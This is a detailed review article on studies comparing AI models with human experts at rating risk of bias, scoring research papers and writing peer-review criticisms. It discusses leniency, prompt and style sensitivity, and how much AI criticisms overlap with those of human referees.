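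The researchers measured how well the three experts agreed, then added a model's answers and measured again. Adding either GPT model did not significantly change overall agreement, so the researchers call these models statistically indistinguishable from experts. Adding either Gemini model lowered agreement significantly, which shows that the test could detect an assessor who differed a lot from the experts.

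The test could not establish that GPT-5 was as good as an expert. Nobody set a margin for how much worse a model could be and still count as equivalent, and 24 papers are too few to rule out a modest difference. The reported p-value of 1.0 is less decisive than it looks because it was corrected for multiple comparisons. If the correction covered all 15 pairs of rater groups, it would have raised any p-value above about 0.07 to 1.0.

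The group's average agreement also understates any gap between the model and the three experts. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half of the pairs still don't involve the model. If experts matched one another 80% of the time and the model matched them 60% of the time, the group's average would fall only to 70%.

The experts agreed only loosely with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha on multiple-choice questions was 0.34, and the researchers stopped using that measure because at least two of the three experts had agreed on 92% of the answers. But a majority among three people is easy to reach, and it is guaranteed when a question has only two possible answers.

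Similar overall scores can also hide different abilities. When given the full papers, GPT-5 found only one of 13 internal contradictions that the human evaluator had found. It found 12 when the researchers supplied just the relevant passages, but choosing those passages requires knowing where the contradictions are. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human had missed, and wrongly reported two. The study's note-taking results are more reassuring. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 75 free-text answers and invented or distorted nothing.

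The Gemini models' main fault was leniency. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, yet the two models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the causal criteria, including credit for evidence about prevention. A review that added up such scores would greatly overstate the evidence that the virus causes breast cancer.

### Rating risk of bias

RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, covers five sources of bias: how the researchers assigned people to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, how the researchers measured outcomes, and how they chose which results to report. The rater marks each as low risk, some concerns or high risk, then gives an overall rating. Trial reports often leave out what the rater needs to know, such as whether doctors could foresee which treatment the next patient would get.

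People also find risk-of-bias assessment difficult. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached an overall kappa of only 0.16. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from early 2025 with published ratings. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 for 100 trials rated with RoB 2, and from 0.27 to 0.39 for another 100 rated with Cochrane's older tool. Disagreement among humans could explain much of the low agreement on RoB 2, but the models also flagged concerns far more often than the published reviewers had.

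A second human assessment helps to separate the two explanations. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses. They compared each trial's published rating with ratings from ChatGPT-o3 and from a new human panel that had not seen the published rating.

| Overall ratings compared | Same rating | Weighted kappa |
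|---|---|---|
| Published reviewers and new panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and new panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and published reviewers | 36% | 0.14 |

The panel judged 11 trials to be at high risk. ChatGPT-o3 and the published reviewers each flagged five of them, but the AI also flagged 12 trials that the panel had not, while the reviewers flagged only one. If reviewers dropped every high-risk trial from their meta-analyses, they would lose 34% of all the trials using the AI's ratings and 12% using the published ones.

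Missing information may explain much of this severity. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the passages that two human reviewers had used to rate 128 studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, so the model didn't have to find the evidence. It matched the reviewers' consensus exactly on 64.5% of ratings and was stricter on 32.6%. The two reviewers had matched each other on 81.2%. When a paper left out a detail, the humans tended to assume that the methods were sound, whereas the model treated the gap as a possible bias in its written justifications. As in the STROBE study, the instructions may sometimes contribute, since Gandhi and colleagues had told ChatGPT-o3 to rely strictly on reported information.

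Adam and colleagues also counted "low" and "probably low" as a match, and did the same for "high" and "probably high", which raised the model's agreement to 91.9%. However, the consensus was low or probably low for 982 of the 1,007 ratings, so always answering "low" would have scored 97.5%. The consensus for the other 25 was "probably high", and the model rated only 15 of those high or probably high.

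Cao and colleagues report much higher agreement for otto-SR, with an AC2 (the version of AC1 for ordered categories) of 0.98 for RoB 2. The four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested scored between 0.17 and 0.45 on the same measure. Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR with ratings that adjudicators had checked, while Nyrhi and colleagues used published ratings as they stood. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the lower figures are a safer guide until another team replicates the otto-SR result.

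### Guidance from Cochrane and other bodies

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews set out a joint policy, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the review's rigour. People must oversee the AI, and authors must report any use that makes or suggests a judgement. They should also consider how much error in the conclusions the review's users could tolerate. In guidance from Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to save time, Gartlehner and colleagues tell authors not to automate any step fully, but encourage them to use AI as a second checker where only one person does the work.

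The case for using AI as a second checker in screening is strong. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. If an AI missed 3.3%, as otto-SR did, and its misses were unrelated to the person's, the two together would miss only about 0.4%. The real figure would be higher because a vague abstract can mislead both, but most of the gain should remain if the team reads every article that either one selects.

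In risk-of-bias assessment, a strict AI second rater creates more work, some of it worthwhile. In the PFAS study, a subject expert reconsidered the 85 ratings on which GPT-5-mini and the human consensus fell on opposite sides of the line between low and high risk. The expert kept the human rating on 40, adopted the model's on 26, and chose something in between on 19. The expert therefore revised 45 ratings that two experienced reviewers had agreed on, though being able to see which ratings were the model's may have influenced these decisions.

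## Do AI ratings of scientific papers match expert ratings?

A risk-of-bias rating covers one property of a study, but conferences, funders and universities also need an overall score or verdict on a paper. AI ratings match expert ratings fairly well for broad distinctions, such as accept or reject, but much less well for picking out the best of many good papers.

### Broad and fine distinctions

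Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared AI and human reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 as talks (orals). The researchers matched the three groups by topic. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every paper once, with identical instructions and no web access.

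| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. None rated orals significantly higher than posters, although the human reviewers clearly had.

A significant difference can still be a weak one. The published test statistics suggest that a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time with GPT, 75% with Claude and 69% with Gemini, counting a tie as half. For the average human rating, the figure is 92%. (These estimates assume that the tests covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, because the statistics don't fit the 200 and 100 that the paper reports.)

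The comparison favours the humans, because their ratings had fed into the conference's decisions and because it compares an average of several human reviewers with a single AI review. But the models may have had an easier task. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, whereas the public copy of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. If the models read the public copies, some of what they detected may have been improvements made after review.

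The models failed to identify the papers ICLR chose for oral presentations, but a second group of experts might have failed too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, they chose almost entirely different ones for special presentations.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI assessments with those on H1 Connect, where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers and rate them as good, very good or exceptional. After training on labelled examples, the best model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing papers with at least three recommendations from papers with no recommendations. When models used a paper's abstract to predict which of the three ratings it received, all of them were right less than half the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

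Part of that drop comes from the reference standard. The easier task left out papers with one or two recommendations, which would have been the hardest to classify. The harder task relied on one expert's rating of each paper, and another expert might have rated the same paper differently.

### Leniency and compression

AI scores can be too high on average (leniency) or too close together (compression). An editor who knows how much a model overrates papers on average can subtract that amount from its scores. Compression doesn't harm a ranking as long as the scores still put papers in the right order, but if a model gives nearly every paper the same score, its scores can't be used to rank them.

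Alharbi's results show both faults in an extreme form. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text. When Qwen also saw the figures, its averages rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points across all groups. When Qwen also acted as editor, its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6 matched them equally often, and presumably accepted nearly every paper because the scores were so high.

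Both models were well over a year old by then, and some newer ones are much harsher. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 papers from the same conference, half of them accepted. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.5 gave an average of 3.55 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 4.68, but Qwen3 VL gave 8.02, so the leniency of AI assessment depends on the model.

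A strong model can be mildly lenient and still rank papers about as well as an expert. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with experts paid by The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform, to assess 45 working papers in economics and social science. On a 0–100 scale, the experts' average rating was 74.2 and the AI's was 80.6. The rank correlation between the AI's ratings and the experts' average rating for each paper was 0.52. This falls to 0.44 after correcting for an average being less noisy than one expert's rating, while the correlation between two experts was 0.43. The sample is too small to show which of these last two correlations is really higher.

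GPT-5 Pro did worse by ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the differences between papers as well as their order. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the experts', compared with 0.57 between experts. This is probably largely because the AI tended to give more moderate ratings to papers that the experts rated very high or very low. The differences also varied by criterion. The AI rated papers 9.6 points higher than the experts did for logic and communication, but 17 points lower for open science, which includes practices such as sharing data.

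AI scores can vary less than human scores even when the averages are nearly the same. In a study in *Frontiers in Research Metrics and Analytics*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had three models score 160 abstracts from a regional conference, using a 1-to-5 scale for each of eight criteria. The models' scores varied less than those of the 14 human reviewers. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were 0.02 points lower than the humans', while ChatGPT-5's were 0.24 higher and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.42 higher.

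ChatGPT and Claude agreed moderately with human reviewers on the overall score and on criteria such as clarity and results, with intraclass correlations of 0.45 to 0.60. For impact, engagement and applicability, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.38. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom see this as a reason to leave these subjective criteria to people. However, experts may not agree on such criteria either. Ratings from pairs of Unjournal experts rating the same paper correlated at 0.18 for how far it advanced knowledge and 0.13 for its global relevance.

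### Sensitivity to the prompt

A model can give the same paper different scores when its instructions change. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with two prompts. GPT-5's scores under the two prompts agreed well for ICLR papers (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76) and moderately for NeurIPS papers (0.47). For the other four models, alpha was near zero or negative, and the researchers conclude that the wording of the prompt influenced those scores more than the paper did.

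That conclusion may be too strong, because alpha also falls when one prompt leads a model to give higher scores, even if the papers stay in the same order. The problem is worse when scores fall in a narrow range, because a small shift in all the scores can be larger than the differences between papers.

GPT-5 was also the model that agreed most with the human reviewers. Its alpha with them was 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for NeurIPS, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 among the reviewers themselves.

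Macharla Vasu and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely insensitive to neutral changes in its instructions. Its reactions to writing style, their main concern, didn't change. But its average score for one set of 126 papers rose from 4.3 to 4.7 as they removed the review criteria and other guidance from the prompt. The study used an acceptance threshold of 4.5, so even this small rise could change the verdict on some papers.

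### Sensitivity to writing style

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether style affects AI scores by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite all 504 papers in a confident style and in a cautious one. They instructed it not to change the scientific content. For example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the cautious one. Six models then reviewed every version.

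| Model | Original | Confident | Cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

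All six models scored the confident versions higher than the cautious ones. This was mostly because they marked the cautious versions down, since only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. When the researchers added qualifying words such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested this way. Gemini scored both the confident and cautious versions more than half a point below the originals, so something about the rewriting other than confidence must also have affected its scores. Separate rewrites in the style of native and non-native English writers made little consistent difference to the overall scores.

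All six models rated the confident versions higher for soundness than the cautious ones, even though the evidence in each paper was the same. One could defend this preference, because a claim that something "may" happen is weaker than a claim that it does. The researchers checked that the rewrites preserved the content, but an automatic measure of factual consistency was lowest for the cautious versions, at 0.895 out of 1. These versions were also unusually cautious, with 13.6 qualifying expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

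The same study reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely than they agreed with one another. For each original paper, the researchers set aside one human reviewer and compared that person's score, and Claude's, with the average of the remaining reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude's scores differed from that average by about 1.1 points and the human reviewers' by about 1.5. The study expresses these results as agreement scores of 0.882 for Claude and 0.835 for the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement.

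Claude's scores can agree well with human reviewers' scores despite its clear bias towards confident writing. The comparison used each paper only as its authors wrote it, so it couldn't show how different wording would have changed the score. Most authors used few qualifying expressions, so the penalty for heavy caution would seldom have applied. Where it did, it would have been small compared with ordinary disagreement. Claude scored the cautious versions only 0.4 points lower on average than the confident ones, much less than the typical gap between a human reviewer and the others. Human reviewers may also reward confident writing, in which case sharing their bias would bring an AI's scores closer to theirs.

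Measuring closeness to human scores also favours moderate scores, because an assessor that gives every paper the average score can come closer to a referee's score than another referee does. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on this measure (0.811 to 0.791), but Gemini's scores were slightly better at predicting which papers the conference accepted.

*Style over Substance?* changes the style of a text while keeping its content fixed. A much larger observational study, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), compares the style of 99,277 UK articles with their scores from ChatGPT and experts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report that in many fields, the length and complexity of the text were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with expert scores. But most of the expert scores were departmental averages, which would weaken any association between them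 and the style of a single article.

### Scoring articles for UK research assessment

Those departmental scores come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which UK panels assess the work of university departments. In 2021, 1,120 experts rated papers for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). The results direct seven years of public research funding. The organisers deleted the scores of individual articles, so researchers testing an AI usually give each article its department's average score. If 90% of a department's papers received four stars and 10% received three, each of its articles is given a score of 3.9.

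*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) compares average expert scores with ChatGPT's scores for 107,212 articles. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the expert scores in 33 of 34 fields, and more strongly than long-term citation rates did in 21. Physics was the main exception. ChatGPT-5 mini did better. When Thelwall compared whole departments, its scores correlated with expert scores more strongly than citation rates did in 31 fields, and the highest correlation was 0.905.

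An AI can reach 0.905 for departments while scoring individual articles badly, because random errors cancel out in an average. If its score for an article is typically wrong by half a star, in no consistent direction, its average for a department with 100 articles will typically be wrong by only a twentieth of a star. But errors that a department's articles share don't cancel out. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, warn that a model might favour one department's writing style or usual methods for reasons unrelated to quality.

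A smaller study had ratings for each article. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, used 58 articles that the University of Sheffield's information school had rated internally. Two versions of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, and the averages correlated moderately with the school's ratings. The models did about as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, and the researchers therefore call the scores guesses rather than evaluations. (They also suggest that the abstract of a published paper may summarise merits that peer review has already confirmed.)

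The scores varied very little. When Gemini read the articles as PDFs, it gave three stars in 95.2% of its 1,740 responses. Langfeldt and colleagues think models struggle to give low scores because they treat every topic as important and rely on authors' favourable accounts of their work. For example, a human reviewer thought one study's results might be useful where it was done but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini credited the same study with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue".

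Averaging repeated scores improves the correlations. Thelwall and Mohammadi found that this worked across a wide range of models on 2,780 medical and life-science articles. Reasoning models had no clear advantage. Thelwall and Yang (2025) suggest in *Implicit and explicit research quality score probabilities from ChatGPT* that averaging works because it draws on the probabilities inside the model.

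For a given article, a model may assign the highest probability to three stars and some to four, but a single response reports only one score. Suppose it would give article A four stars in 20% of runs and article B in 5%, and three stars otherwise. With one run each, A scores higher 19% of the time, and the two usually tie. With five runs each, A has the higher average about 57% of the time, and with thirty, about 95%. Averaging reveals differences hidden by rounding to whole stars and reduces random variation between runs, but it can't correct a bias that appears in every run.

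### Sorting a pile or deciding one case

These results support using AI scores to roughly rank a large number of papers, provided someone has checked that the chosen model separates good papers from bad. Alharbi's two models would have been almost useless for this, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been some help. It scored a randomly chosen accepted ICLR paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

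Suppose an organiser uses scores of that quality to rank 1,000 papers, and reviewers would accept 500 of them. If the scores of acceptable and unacceptable papers follow bell curves of equal width, the 200 lowest-scoring papers will include nearly 50 acceptable ones. The organiser could reasonably send those 200 to reviewers last. Rejecting them unread would lose about a tenth of the acceptable papers, although a different human committee would also have rejected some of those acceptable papers.

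A score is much weaker evidence about a single paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted Claude's scores into probabilities of acceptance and measured the average squared difference from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The result was 0.215. Perfect prediction would give 0, and giving every paper a 50% chance would give 0.25. Predicting every verdict with 69% confidence, and being right 69% of the time, would give about the same result as Claude's scores.

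Claude also gave different verdicts on the native and non-native versions of 16% of the papers, with the changes split almost evenly between the two directions. An editor could reduce this instability by averaging several runs, but averaging would not remove the penalty for cautious writing.

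## Do AI reviewers raise the same criticisms as expert reviewers?

An AI reviewer raises about as many of a human referee's criticisms as a second human referee does, and specialists judge most AI criticisms to be correct. But AI reviewers tend to raise the same criticisms as one another, and they often misjudge what is normal in a field.

The most detailed evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items on 82 papers. The papers ranged from particle physics to neurology and came from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the papers' authors had posted their original manuscripts online, so the AI reviewers could read the same version the referees had read.

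The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since superseded. They worked as agents that could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, excluding the publishers' sites. The researchers told each one to write at most five criticisms, starting with the most significant.

### Rating each criticism

The scientists rated criticisms of papers in their own subfields for correctness, significance and evidence. A criticism also had to be clearly stated to count as correct. Complaints about typos counted as marginally significant.

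A criticism that failed one rating was not given the next. If a referee wrongly complains that a study has no control group, there is no point in asking how important the complaint is. The researchers call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well evidenced.

In the table, the percentages and significance scores are averages across papers. The last column is an estimate from the published totals.

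| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct items (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Fully positive items per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | 5.0 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 2.2 |

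All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. Even when incorrect criticisms are included, 59% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were both correct and significant, compared with 50% of the top-rated human's.

The human does better in the last column. The top-rated referee made about ten criticisms per paper, five of them fully positive, while GPT-5.2 made about four, with two or three fully positive. An author would therefore get about twice as many useful criticisms from the best referee. The researchers describe the five-item limit as a stricter standard for the AI, but it may also have helped the AI. The prompt told the models to raise only significant issues, whereas referees often mention small errors too, which helps the author but lowers the referee's average.

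The scientists chose the top-rated human for each paper after rating all the criticisms. The top-rated humans therefore probably look better than they would on other papers, since a referee whose criticisms happened to get generous ratings was more likely to be chosen. This makes GPT-5.2's higher share of fully positive items more impressive. But an editor can't know in advance which referee will be best, so a comparison with an average referee would be more useful.

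The raters could also tell which criticisms came from an AI. Their form labelled the AI reviews "AI Reviewer" 1 to 3, and every AI criticism followed the same template of a claim, quotations and comments. Knowing the source could have made the raters harsher or more lenient. The template may also have raised the AI's scores for evidence, because it required quotations, which referees rarely include.

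Criticisms can also be rated "incorrect" for different reasons. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which reuses these ratings to test fact-checking software, reports that many of the criticisms marked incorrect contained errors of judgement rather than fact. In one case, Claude cited a 2024 analysis to criticise a 2022 manuscript. The specialist thought the claims in the criticism were fine but marked it incorrect because the manuscript's authors could not have known about the later work.

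When two specialists rated the same criticisms for correctness, they agreed more about the AI criticisms (Cohen's kappa of 0.47) than about the human ones (0.12). This may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot.

### Measuring overlap

To compare what reviewers criticised, the researchers separated each item's target (the part of the paper it concerns) from its criticism, and counted two items as similar only if they shared both. For example, if one referee says that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their items share a target but not a criticism. GPT-5.4 compared the pairs of items, and the researchers corrected its totals for its known error rates.

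| One human's items that also appear in | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human's review | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI's review | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| At least one of three AI reviews | 83.0% | 46.3% |

By this measure, one AI reviewer can replace a human referee about as well as another human can, even though it makes about half as many criticisms (4.2 per review compared with 8.8). Three AI reviewers comment on most of the parts of a paper that a human referee criticised, but make fewer than half of that referee's criticisms. The study doesn't report the same figure for three other humans, so this doesn't show that a new panel of referees would do better.

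Because AI reviewers repeat one another, three of them together raise only 46.3% of the human criticisms. If each had an independent 27.1% chance of raising a given human criticism, together they would raise about 61% (1 − (1 − 0.271)³).

This repetition looks even more striking when pairs of criticisms are compared. Between two AI reviews of the same paper, 20.9% of pairs are similar, compared with 3.4% between two human reviews. These percentages are lower than those in the table because they are shares of all possible pairs rather than of each reviewer's criticisms. For example, if two referees each make eight criticisms, there are 64 possible pairs, so two matches would be only 3% of the pairs but a quarter of each referee's criticisms.

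The sixfold gap between AI and human pairs arises partly because AI reviews are shorter. Two AI reviews with four items each form 16 pairs of items, so a rate of 20.9% means about three matches, or nearly one per item. Two human reviews with nine items each form 81 pairs, so a rate of 3.4% also means about three matches, but only one for every three items. Per item, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as often as humans do.

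The study's design probably encouraged some of this repetition. All three models received the same instructions, which ranked the journal's criteria by priority and told them to choose only the most important problems. Editors, by contrast, often choose referees who will look at different parts of the work. Different prompts might make AI reviews more varied, but the study did not test this.

In one case, all three models objected to a claim that a program for simulating atoms needed a thousand times less training data than an older one. The new program was trained on 133 structures, and the version of the older one used for comparison was trained on 133,500. Claude and Gemini both noted that the two programs had not been tested on the same amount of data. GPT-5.2 questioned whether the test examples were too similar to the training examples. The specialist thought all three reviews made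 very similar points and would miss many of the substantial points a human had raised.

AI reviewers also find problems that the referees missed. About 26% of their criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the paper. Specialists judged 81.8% of these correct and 48.1% fully positive, almost the same share as for the top-rated humans' criticisms. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the AI criticisms that matched a human one.

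The figure for human pairs is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%, and the sample used to measure GPT-5.4's error rates contained no pairs of human criticisms. Some of the referees' reports had also been public for years, so the models may have learned from them in training, which blocking the publishers' sites couldn't undo. Overlap with human referees may therefore be lower on new manuscripts.

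### Longer reviews

An AI with no length limit will match more human criticisms simply because it makes more criticisms. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, using 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. They had GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout review the versions of the manuscripts that the human referees had seen. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human ones.

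GPT-5.5 then split every review into separate points and looked for matches. For ICLR papers, GPT-5 raised 52% of the human reviewers' criticisms, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of the other humans' criticisms. For *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 33% and 14%.

To correct for length, Fichtl and colleagues counted only as many of the AI's criticisms as one human reviewer typically makes, and averaged the result over every possible selection of that size. Suppose the AI makes N criticisms, a typical human makes K, and m of the AI's criticisms match a particular human one. The share of selections that include at least one match is

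1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. If only one criticism matches, this equals K/N. For example, if the AI makes 24 criticisms and a human typically makes 8, a match counts as one third. After this correction, GPT-5 was about level with a human reviewer, much as in the larger study.

The correction in effect picks the AI's criticisms at random. An AI would probably do better if it could identify its own best points, but could do worse if it ranked them badly. In practice, an author who receives the long review gets all the matching criticisms but also has to read the rest.

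Strong models, at least, were more likely to raise humans' important criticisms than their minor ones. Before the length correction, GPT-5 raised 46% of the human criticisms that GPT-5.5 classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended improvements and 12% of those classed as minor. Llama and Qwen raised only 22% and 26% of the essential criticisms. In the *Nature*-family study, one AI covered 36.3% of the fully positive human criticisms, compared with about 27% of all human criticisms.

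GPT-5.5 judged how essential each criticism was from the review, without seeing the paper, so a forceful referee may have made a weak point look essential. The matches between AI and expert criticisms are also uncertain. A simpler method that compared the meanings of sentences gave almost the same overall coverage (36% rather than 37%), but the two methods often disagreed about which criticisms matched. The overall rate of overlap is therefore more reliable than a claim that an AI found a particular criticism.

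These studies can't show whether AI reviewers would find a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting a paper. Every paper in the *Nature*-family study eventually appeared in a journal, as did the 31 *Nature Communications* papers, which Fichtl and colleagues selected by searching titles for AI-related words. The ICLR sample included 29 rejected papers, but GPT-5 still gave the ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers, even though it wrote far longer lists of faults.

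### What AI reviewers ask authors to do

Human reviewers proposed a specific remedy for 69% of the weaknesses they raised, and GPT-5 proposed one for every weakness it raised. GPT-5 asked for new experiments or analyses in 61% of its requests, compared with 36% for human reviewers. Humans more often asked authors to explain or rewrite something (56%, compared with 33% for GPT-5). GPT-5's requests may take longer to meet, because a new experiment can take months and an explanation may take only an afternoon.

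The instructions may account for some of this. Fichtl and colleagues asked for actionable criticism in the weaknesses section and told the model to leave unclear passages for later. *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written reviews, found fewer constructive suggestions in AI reviews than in human ones (4.5 versus 7.2 per review), but many more evaluative claims (18.3 versus 6.9). The two studies classified comments differently, and it is too early to say whether AI reviews are generally more constructive.

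Specialists in the *Nature*-family study also often complained about excessive demands. Their written comments described 260 weaknesses of AI reviews, which the researchers sorted into 16 types. The most common were ignorance of a field's norms (54 comments), demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46), and claims that something was missing when it was there (37). The comments were optional, so these numbers don't measure how often each fault occurred. The list also covers only AI reviews, and human referees may well make some of the same mistakes.

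An AI reviewer can misjudge a field's norms, as GPT-5.2 did with a paper from an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The physicists had fitted curves to their data, fixing some parameters at values taken from simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the paper didn't list those values or provide the full statistical model. A specialist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant. CERN keeps this material internally, and physicists there aren't normally expected to publish it.

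An editor deciding on this paper needed to know whether it met the requirements of particle physics, and it did. GPT-5.2's demand would have been reasonable in many other fields, and one could argue that particle physics should change its practice to meet it.

A field's norms also affect how a reviewer judges a number. Claude criticised a study of farming and biodiversity for making global projections from models whose main variables explained only 5 to 36% of the variation. The specialist replied that the AI did not understand "how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive. That is a good defence of the best model, but it does not address the one whose variables explained 5%. Claude was too severe by the standards of ecology, but the projections may still be unreliable.

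In other cases, an AI raised a problem that was hard to fix. Claude objected that a study of brain disorders used maps of gene activity from healthy donors. The specialist accepted the point, but thought the authors could not realistically fix it with the data they had. A human referee might have asked for a sentence about the limitation instead of treating it as a threat to the paper's validity.

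### Missing what is in the paper

Claude also criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for ignoring climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The authors had corrected for this with an equation in their methods section that adjusted the models' output to match measurements from 2012 to 2017, and the specialist cited the line numbers.

The researchers blame the way agents handle long material. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises the earlier part and may lose details. This seems plausible for a paper with many supplementary files, but other cases have simpler causes. For example, Gemini's review of a paper on a powerful brain scanner wrongly listed the imaging methods as missing. The methods section described them, but not under a separate subheading.

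An editor from another field could catch this kind of error by searching the manuscript or asking the author. The CERN error is harder for them to catch because GPT-5.2 was right that the information was missing. They would have to know what physicists usually publish, which the paper doesn't explain.

### Inspecting code and checking methods

In their comments, the specialists also described 132 strengths of the AI reviews. The most common was statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), followed by inspection of the authors' code (28) and technical knowledge of the field (27).

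In a typical example of code inspection, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation in a paper on quantum calculations for solids with the authors' program. It showed that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. The specialist was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it would take too much time.

Gemini found a more serious problem in a paper about a wireless health-monitoring patch. The authors said the patch took up to 800 readings a second, enough to record vibrations of up to 400 cycles a second, but their program paused for half a second between readings, which limited it to about two a second. Judging by a note in the code, the pause kept the data connection from clogging.

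The specialist said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find this. The specialist added that if the authors had used that program, the paper's core data were wrong, and the authors might have measured over a wire while claiming the system was wireless. But the posted code may not have been the version they ran in the experiment, so an editor would need to ask them before concluding that the result was false.

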